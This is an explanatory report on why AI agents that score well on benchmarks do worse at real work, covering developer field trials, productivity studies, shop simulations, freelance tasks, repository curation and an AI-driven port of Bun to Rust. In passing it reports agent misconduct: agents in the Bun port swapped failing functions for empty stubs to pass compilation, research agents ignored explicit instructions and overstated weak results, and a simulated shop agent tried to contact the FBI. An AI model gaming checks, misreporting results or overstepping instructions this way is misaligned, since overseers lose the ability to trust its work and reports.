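After its first audit, OpenAI pointed to GDPval, a benchmark with tasks from professionals and trained reviewers as graders, and called the approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Expert grading suits testing better than training. If an expert needs ten minutes per attempt, a group of 64 rollouts takes nearly 11 hours to grade. Experts are also noisy graders, as METR's maintainers showed when they rejected a third of the patches their own projects had merged.

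They can probably get more done in the same time by preparing the grader in advance. Wei makes this point about tests, which take work to write but can then check any number of solutions quickly. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, rubrics written by a model with access to reference answers were about as useful as rubrics written by people.

Outcomes that take months are harder to use for training. People find out whether a design was good when they have to extend the code. By then the AI developer would have replaced the model many times, and nobody can reset the project to see how another design would have worked. The developer could shorten the wait by having a second agent extend the code immediately and scoring the result, but this would again reward only what the score measures.

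### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

This matters less if training on checkable work also improves performance on work that can't be checked. In the invented job, the 50% would then rise along with the 90%.

Within coding, the training seems to carry over well. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks with hidden tests or similar checks. The model's scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points, and the gains held in two harnesses not used in training. On SWE-Marathon, where each task is a build that takes several hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. This is good evidence that such training teaches more than the training tasks themselves. But these results are all pass rates on coding benchmarks, so they measure little of the other 70% of the job, and the behaviours that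 changed were ones the training reward favoured.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests whether gains transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks. It compares training on mathematics with training on open-ended chat, and rewards from a verifier with rewards from a reward model, which scores answers according to learned preferences. Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. When the rewards came from a verifier, however, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off whichever prompts were used. The experiments used small models and single replies, and the judges of the open-ended answers have biases, but this is the most direct evidence here against relying on gains from checkable tasks to carry over to open-ended ones. The results also suggest that developers could train on more open-ended tasks without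 losing much performance on checkable ones.

Unchecked skills may still carry over in a weaker sense, improving at a similar pace but from a lower starting point. METR raised this possibility after its first study because the agent had made decent though incomplete progress on documentation and code quality. METR's later data are too imprecise to settle the question. Across all five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. Among only the models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

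## How agents that score well perform in field trials

The four views differ on what causes the gap but share the assumption that it is large enough to be worth closing. Measuring it requires a field trial, in which agents, or people working with them, do real jobs under ordinary conditions.

The result of a field trial depends on the model, its harness, the user's skill, the time colleagues spend reviewing the work, and how the organisation arranges all this. Researchers can isolate one of these factors by varying it at random and leaving the rest unchanged. To isolate the training environment, a developer would have to train one copy of a model in a crude simulation and another in a faithful one, then assign both at random to the same live work. None of the trials described here did that. Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 came closer, but it tested learning from users rather than better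 simulation.

Most trials instead compare how much people get done with AI and without it, whereas G(π) compares one agent's results in its sandbox and at work. An agent can save its user time even if it succeeds 40 percentage points less often at work than in its sandbox. It can also have no gap and still waste time if the user would have been faster alone.

### METR's trial with 16 developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects were mature, with 1.1 million lines of code on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.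 Those who could mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The quantity of interest was

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

The developers reported their own times, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They described each task before the coin flip, so splitting one task into several or writing more code than it needed couldn't make AI look more helpful than it was.

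The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Random assignment isolates the effect of allowing AI for these people on these projects. It doesn't show whether the model, the editor or the developers' inexperience with Cursor was to blame (only 44% had used it before). Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other nine. They also warn against applying the result to other settings or later models, and it is now out of date. The finding about beliefs may stay relevant longer. These developers misjudged the effect of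 a tool they had just been using by almost 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

### Why the follow-up gave an unreliable answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the raw estimates along with an explanation of why it doesn't trust them:

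| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning from the first (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem is that a coin flip can only randomize the tasks developers submit. By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

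A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. AI reduces the total from 36 hours to about 17.4, a saving of 52%. If the developer holds back the long task, the trial measures a saving of 4%.

METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out in this way, which limits the bias, but the missing developers include the keenest users of AI. One developer who stayed completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off other developers. Some participants ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they could hardly say how long any one task had taken.

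METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right, because the estimate for the returning developers is 37 points lower than the original estimate, but its interval still includes zero.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Observational data avoid this problem, because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within twelve months. The officer measured output by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) merged per engineer per month. The company provided AI coding tools without limits on use, so the paper regards the company's results as an upper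 bound on what other firms could expect.

They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this came from AI, they used a method called staggered difference-in-differences. It compares each developer's output after starting to use AI with the same developer's output before, and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI didn't change. The answer depends a good deal on how they do the subtraction:

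| Estimate | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Raw average per active developer | 2.09 |
| Same developer before and after, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| The same, allowing for anything that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 |
| Average effect, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 or 1.18, depending on the method |

He and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.46. The two lowest estimates are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that the methods behind those two attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to calendar time rather than AI, and so understate an effect that grows with use. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so even the preferred estimate is less reliable than one from a randomized trial.

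Under the preferred estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later as use accumulated. The later gain could mean that developers were learning to use the tools or that the models were getting better. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by looking for jumps in output after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. As a check, they also tested for a jump after an imaginary release in August 2025, and found one as large as those after the real releases. Field data like these therefore can't show whether a model that scores higher on benchmarks also does better at work, even when the benchmark gain is large.

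Although the target was public, people don't seem to have gamed it, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review also changed in ways the company's target didn't measure. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% by the end, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses most of what makes code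 hard to maintain. METR found that maintainers reject about half of the patches that pass automatic tests, so a company that reviews less will probably merge more code that maintainers would have rejected.

### From code written to software used

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (May 2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work further, from typing code to releasing a product. They study more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

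| Output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The headline comparison, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release. Demirer and colleagues calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article. The 30% comes from the other two generations, which together raised commits by 140%, so the drop is still steep.

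Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it, X, with human effort, H. In its simplest form, with equal weights, one stage looks like this:

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If X and H both start at 1 and AI raises X to 2.8 while people do no more than before, Y rises to only 1.24. Y never exceeds 1.26, however far AI raises X. This example assumes equal weights, but with any weights a low σ means people soon become the bottleneck.

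Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that more have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them; the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which many coding agents work on.

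### Two unpublished research questions

In the studies above, people chose the tasks and put the agents' work to use. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed most of that help. They gave each of two agents the central question of a different unpublished paper submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The papers' findings weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open harness, with six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

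The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed research directions much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

Judging by the logs, the agents seem to have had enough money and time. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times but never got an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions about the length of the paper and how long to spend exploring.

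Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness for the model, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness probably doesn't explain them.

The result is telling because it contrasts with results from checkable research. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how fast a small language model trains. Both kinds of work use much the same tools, but the open-ended questions also required the agents to decide what evidence would be convincing and when to start again, and no program scored those decisions.

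### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

The comparison that G(π) calls for needs the same job in a simulation and in reality. Running a small shop is one of the few jobs that researchers have tried in both. In Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, a model manages a simulated vending machine with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information from the web. The customers are a formula, which works roughly like this:

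daily sales = base sales × price effect × weekday × month × weather × variety + noise

The price effect depends on how far the agent's price is from a reference price and on how sensitive buyers of that product are.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. The average overstates its performance because net worth includes unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than the initial $500. Results also varied widely between runs. In the worst Claude run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee was still charged to its account.

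In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula for demand | Anthropic employees, who could message the agent |
| Suppliers | Replies written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, posing as a wholesaler |
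| Restocking | A second software agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Outcome | Average gain in net worth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A loss with Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

The most important difference is probably that the real customers could talk, while the simulated ones were a formula that could buy less when prices rose but couldn't ask for a discount. The employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one of them pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and pricing them below cost. It also passed up a profitable sale when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent said it would keep the request in mind.

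The simulation did give some warning of the strangest episode. One afternoon, the shop agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Several Vending-Bench runs had shown that models could lose track of their situation over a long job and rarely recover, though none had produced these exact events.

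These results don't give a value for G(π), because the models were different and the real shop was partly staged. Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers, since many deliberately tried to make the agent misbehave. A shop in an ordinary office might have lost less money.

Anthropic's December *Project Vend* (2025) report describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent also got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that displayed what each item had cost. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic hadn't trained a model to run a shop, so the improvement came from better general models and a better harness, not from a better simulated shop. Because Anthropic changed both the models and the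 harness, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Adding a second agent as chief executive to make the shop stricter helped less than expected. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

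Andon Labs has since added some of these problems to its simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a related test in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. Competition lowers everyone's takings, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but models still seem to have plenty of room to improve even in the simulation.

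Real-world data are still limited. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* lists seven real machines, six models and more than 500 users. Total sales were just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, which is too little to rank the models precisely.

### Freelance projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests agents on whole projects instead of a continuing business. The researchers bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers who had already completed them for clients, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the original brief and files and has to produce the finished work.

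Human evaluators then compare the agent's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or about six projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is only a starting point.

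The agents failed even though the index leaves out much of what makes real freelancing difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming, which agents might have done well, because their evaluation platform couldn't display it. The test contains no careless clients, changing systems or failed logins, so these can't explain the low score. The agents lacked skill at kinds of work that earlier benchmarks had hardly tested, because those benchmarks focused on software and written research.

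### The size of the gap, its trend and its causes

These studies measure hours, pull requests, dollars and acceptance by reviewers, so no single number describes the gap, but they suggest that it widens as agents do more of a job alone. Developers who choose the tasks and correct the results now seem to benefit from agents, perhaps producing 50% more at a company where conditions are favourable. But agents that had to deliver a complete research paper or design project produced very little that experts would accept. The jobs also differed in other ways, so this pattern is a reasonable guess that the studies did not measure directly.

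Field results for assisted programming are fairly clearly improving. Results from METR's returning developers and from the company He and colleagues studied both suggest this, although each study has a serious weakness, and part of the improvement comes from users learning what to delegate. The shop improved too. The trend is much harder to judge for long unsupervised projects, because nobody has published a comparable series of results in which the harness and the graders stayed the same.

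Several of the disappointing results have little to do with training environments:

- The developers' belief that AI had saved them time was their own error of judgement.
- The −4% in METR's second trial may reflect mostly which tasks people were willing to submit.
- Overloaded reviewers and the small rise in releases come largely from the limited time of the people further down the line. An agent trained in a perfect replica would still have to wait for them, though cleaner code would take them less time to check.
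- Weak demand for new apps depends on the public as well as on the quality of the software.
- A good part of the first shop's losses disappeared after Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, without any training in shopkeeping.

The rejected research papers are harder to explain. The agents worked with real tools and real data, so an unrealistic simulation is an unlikely cause. A more plausible cause is a lack of training in research judgement, which is hard for a program to score. The models may also have lacked the ability for reasons that a different training environment would not have fixed.

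Training is a more plausible cause of the remaining two results. Anthropic thinks the shop agent gave away so much because its training had rewarded being helpful. If so, the fault is in what training rewards, not in how closely it copies a shop. The other result comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, output rose by 12%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. We would expect this difference if agents had practised mostly on tidy, modern code, but the newer repositories also use newer programming languages and tools, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

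## Old codebases and build systems

A repository is useful for training only if software can repeatedly install it, build it and grade changes to it without human help. Old company systems tend to fail all three requirements, so agents might practise mostly on tidy, modern code.

### How a repository qualifies

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They look for two consecutive versions of a project where the second fixes a problem in the first. The earlier version becomes the starting state, and the difference between the two, excluding the tests, is the known fix. Engineers install the project in a container by hand and run the tests several times with the fix in place. They keep the task only if the tests that failed before the fix now pass every time. Tests that pass both before and after the fix check that an agent hasn't broken anything else.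 One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that an agent can cheat by opening later versions of the project, so the builder also has to hide those.

The build also has to run without a person. In *MindForge* (2026), the instructions to an environment-building agent include a setting that stops package installers from pausing for input. *ProgramGym* (2026) uses one script to download the compiler and other dependencies and a second to build the project offline, so a successful build shows that no dependency is missing. Installing the newest version of everything often doesn't work, because an older project may need a compiler from the time it was written.

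Each requirement removes a different kind of software:

| Requirement | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The code is public | Company systems, and projects that depend on a company's private packages |
| It installs in a container, usually on Linux | Programs for other operating systems, licensed compilers, old languages that need a mainframe |
| It builds unattended | Builds that rely on one machine's settings or on someone answering questions |
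| Tests fail before a known fix and pass after it | Code without tests, and behaviour that only the staff could check |

*Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how many projects get filtered out. It drew 385 C and C++ projects at random from GitHub, excluding homework and those with fewer than 50 stars (users' bookmarks). Twelve graduate students spent about 150 hours trying to build them, and only 148 (38%) made it into the benchmark. The rest were made for another operating system, contained nothing worth building, lacked files or dependencies that nobody could replace, or produced errors that the students couldn't fix. The sample was entirely public and projects didn't need tests to be included, so the share of all projects that would qualify for training is probably lower still.

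Curators also supply information that the code lacks. Deng and colleagues add written requirements to each task, along with the names of any functions the tests expect, because the original discussion of a problem is often spread over messages, screenshots and links. An agent working in a company would have to find this information itself.

### One change in two systems

Suppose a business wants its billing software to accept ten-digit customer numbers instead of eight-digit ones (both systems here are invented). In the curated repository, the task description specifies which inputs the program should now accept. The agent finds the length check in two files, edits both and runs the existing tests. If the edits break invoice printing, a test fails within a minute and its output includes the function's name.

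The other system is twenty years old and written in COBOL, a business language from 1959. The agent finds the length check here too, but the customer number also takes up exactly eight characters in a file that another program reads every night. That program finds each field by its position, so two more digits would shift every field that follows. Its code is in a repository the agent can't see. A third place in the code treats numbers beginning with 9 differently, and no comment explains why. One person in accounts knows that these numbers belong to dealers, who get quarterly invoices.

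The agent could get the information it has lacked so far by asking the right person a good question, but the lack of feedback is harder to make up for. The only licensed compiler is on a server that the agent isn't allowed to use, so it can't check whether its change compiles. There are no tests, and the nightly program might accept the shifted file without reporting an error, so the first sign of trouble could be a batch of wrong invoices.

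### Rebuilding software that no longer builds

An agent in an unfamiliar codebase must first set up the project, a step that *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) calls a "fragile bottleneck". In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the agent gets a fresh copy of the project and a nearly empty Linux container. It succeeds only if it produces every program file on a list that students drew up.

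The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, built 100 of the 148 projects (67.6%). The students' failures suggest that few of the rest of the original 385 were feasible. CompileAgent, an earlier system, built only about 50% of the 148, compared with 89% of a set of 100 popular projects. Popular projects have better documentation, and models may remember how to build them. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

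The most common cause of failure was a missing package or the wrong version of one. Agents also gave up after a few attempts, or didn't try a project's second build method when the first one failed. Another experiment, with OpenAI's o3-mini, measured how much the lack of instructions mattered:

| What the agent received | Projects built completely |
|---|---|
| The project's front-page description | 48.0% |
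| Instructions that a language model searched for | 63.1% |
| The instructions that the students had located | 68.2% |

Better information therefore raised the success rate by 20 percentage points without any change to the model or the code. For 39 of the projects, the instructions were outside the repository, so an agent in a training environment without internet access could not have read them.

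A weak check would have hidden many of the failures. The best agent produced at least one program file for 85.2% of projects, and earlier tools counted that as success. *EnvPilot* (2026) similarly criticizes EnvBench, a project setup benchmark that relies on commands finishing without an error and on analysis of the code without running it. *EnvPilot*'s own benchmark has 112 tasks in nine languages and requires the agent to get at least one of the project's test suites running. This is a better check, but it again leaves out projects without tests. The 54 repositories in *EnvAgent* (2026) are also a selective group. A research platform had labelled 21 of them "reproducible research", and the other 33 come from a collection of popular software.

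Work on version migration depends on surviving evidence of how the old software behaved. *RELAY* (2026) describes RepoRescue, a set of older Python and Java repositories that no longer work in modern environments. The agent may change the source code and is judged by the project's historical tests. *RELAY* itself covers a stricter task, in which the old source must stay unchanged. It checks a restored build with an input known to have crashed the program. This provides feedback without a test suite, but confirms only one piece of behaviour.

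### COBOL without the company

*COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically on COBOL substantially outperforms general-purpose models at writing COBOL and translating between it and Java. Experienced COBOL developers agreed that it was more reliable, especially for migration, but still considered human oversight and knowledge of the wider system essential. Writing and translating programs is only a small part of the billing change, where the difficulties were the nightly program, the dealers and the compiler.

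Testing an agent on the whole job would require a real company's code. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) argues that without realistic collections of production COBOL, nobody can rigorously benchmark tools for modernising it. It has agents write a correct program from a specification, then make it progressively worse with patterns taken from real production code. The resulting programs are structured like old code, but each began from a written specification, whereas a real system's code often no longer matches its specification. An agent could use these programs to practise reading tangled COBOL, but wouldn't learn to ask staff, such as the accounts department, about rules that aren't written down.

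### Private code that is not old

Deng and colleagues bought 18 private codebases from startups to see how agents do on code that models are unlikely to have trained on. These tasks have the same advantages as the public ones, including a working environment, tests and written requirements. Two models have results on both sets:

| Model | 731 public tasks | 276 private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 15.7% |
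| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% |

The drop might come from models' unfamiliarity with the code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) cites evidence that models exploit learned associations between a problem's description and where the fix belongs in a well-known repository. In private code, they would have to search for that location. The code's age can't explain the drop, because early-stage startups don't have twenty-year-old code.

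However, the gap may have other causes. Deng and colleagues give a limit of 50 turns per task, while Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard gives 250 for the public tasks, yet both report the same 42.7% score for Claude Sonnet 4. The public runs may therefore have had five times as many turns as the startup runs. The startups' tasks may also be harder. *SWE-QA* (2025), where models answer questions about code instead of changing it, found a smaller gap. Models averaged 68.6 points on 12 well-known repositories and 65.0 on three from a newer collection. That difference is small compared with the range across individual repositories, from 62 to 75.

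Scores on private code have since risen a great deal. In June 2026, Wombatech, which compiles published results, listed 47.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the private tasks and 59.1% for GPT-5.4 on the public ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on the public tasks, but Anthropic used its own harness, so that score isn't comparable with either. The figures are second-hand and the 12-point gap is between two different models, so they suggest only weakly that unfamiliar code is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2025.

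### Porting Bun in 11 days

The most striking success on a large codebase is the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript that has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so he has a stake in the port looking successful. He says the port cost about $165,000 at list prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

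He began with three hours of discussion with the model about how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, which became a written guide. Other agents worked out when the program should release each piece of memory, something Rust needs to know and Zig leaves to the programmer. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. None of the code worked at this point. A series of checks then told the agents what to fix:

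| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Compiler | About 16,000 errors |
| First run of the tests on the build servers | 972 failing test files |
| Use and review after all the tests had passed | 19 known regressions (things that used to work) |

The middle row best shows how much the port depended on its tests. The code had compiled and two agents had reviewed it, yet close to a quarter of Bun's roughly 4,170 test files still failed. Two days later, 23 failed. The suite makes over a million separate checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version without any changes. Sumner reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests.

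The port also depended on Sumner's supervision and experience. Within minutes, agents sharing a directory began to undo each other's work, and he had to restrict their commands. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these, so somebody had to notice the workaround, and Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such changes. He had also ported a similar program by hand five years earlier. But one engineer over 11 days is very little supervision for half a million lines of code.

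In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that the same tests had missed many bugs in the Zig version, so passing them doesn't show that a million lines of new code that nobody reviewed works. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, but the argument is good. Some of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Another occurred because an agent left in a placeholder value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached but the tests did not.

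Kelley's argument is weaker as a case against the port as a whole, because the tests weren't the only check. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had slipped through before, except in the roughly 4% of the code exempt from these checks. Agents could also compare each new file with the old one, and Sumner read many of the pairs side by side. Outside evidence is fairly encouraging. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the new version stayed stable when running a script that had leaked memory until the old version crashed. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic had put the port into wide use by July. The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed on 20 August, three months after the merge.

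In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely concludes that anyone repeating the port would need an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a large budget. Nobody has tried the same port without one of these, so it is uncertain how much each contributed. The order of events suggests that the tests found most of the individual errors, while Sumner corrected the process when a check could be passed in the wrong way.

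### Age, size, secrecy or missing tests

The Bun case suggests that size is the least serious of the four problems, at least when the work can be divided by file and the old program defines the right answer. Size could matter more for a change like the one to the customer number, where one edit affects distant parts of the system. The slowdown in METR's first trial, which used large, mature projects, is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect of size.

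Age seems to make codebases harder for agents indirectly, as packages disappear, instructions go missing and the people who knew the rules leave. Zhang and colleagues' agents recovered much of their lost performance once they had the right instructions. An old project that still has a working container and a good test suite might give an agent little trouble. Secrecy separately lowers agents' performance, since they did worse even on young, well-prepared private code, but the size of this effect is uncertain and it appears to be shrinking.

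Missing tests probably do the most harm, along with the unwritten rules that tests would have recorded. The evidence is indirect, because benchmarks need some automatic check and so exclude the untested code that would provide direct evidence. Researchers could fairly easily run a direct experiment by taking well-tested repositories and hiding the whole test suite from half of the agents until grading. This would measure the effect of losing feedback from tests, but not the effect of losing rules that nobody wrote down.

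## Unclear instructions and real users

Agents can lack unwritten knowledge even in jobs much smaller than changing a billing system. One task in Calendar Gym, the OpenEnv environment that Turing built, is to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 89% of the time when the instruction gave the calendar's exact identifier, but only 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

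Calendar Gym imitates Google Calendar and has more than 25 tools. After each session, a database query checks the result, for example whether Alice has the role of writer or owner on the calendar bob-projects. When the instructions were vaguer, agents took the first calendar that seemed to match, looked up the same item repeatedly, or made up an identifier.

Turing sells training environments and ran these tests itself. It doesn't identify the models or say how many tasks it used, and it reports both rates under this single errand. The OpenEnv maintainers describe the rates as results for several tasks in Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). The 48-point drop is good evidence of a weakness, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how large that weakness is.

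The agents could probably have found the right calendar by listing Bob's calendars, and Turing recommends that they look up and check an identifier before using it. If Bob has two project calendars, though, the agent has to ask which one to use.

### Why training instructions leave so little open

A typical grader compares the final state with one expected state, so the instruction has to determine that state. If the wording fits k equally likely outcomes and the agent can't ask for clarification, it will succeed at most 1/k of the time on average. Training on such a task would also teach the agent the wrong thing, namely which reading the builder had in mind, because the expected state is the same in every rollout.

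Benchmark builders remove ambiguity from their tasks. SWE-bench Verified leaves out issues with too little detail, and SWE-Bench Pro adds written requirements to each task. People who report real problems are less careful. For example, *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real issue that consists of a title and one sentence asking for a certain mathematical function to print as plain text.

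Users also contradict themselves and change their minds. An employee might tell an agent on Monday to keep her Fridays free, then ask it on Wednesday to move Maria's call to Friday. While the agent is working, she adds that half an hour will do. To grade the agent's response, a builder has to decide which instruction takes priority and what the agent should do if the last message arrives after the invitation has gone out. This takes much more work than filling in a template.

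### Bug reports with the details removed

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured what happens when details are missing. For their benchmark, later named Ambig-SWE, GPT-4o rewrote the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified as summaries that were meant to be too abstract to solve. The median summary kept only 3% of the original's named entities. The agents worked under three conditions:

- Full: the agent gets the original issue and can't ask questions.
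- Hidden: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
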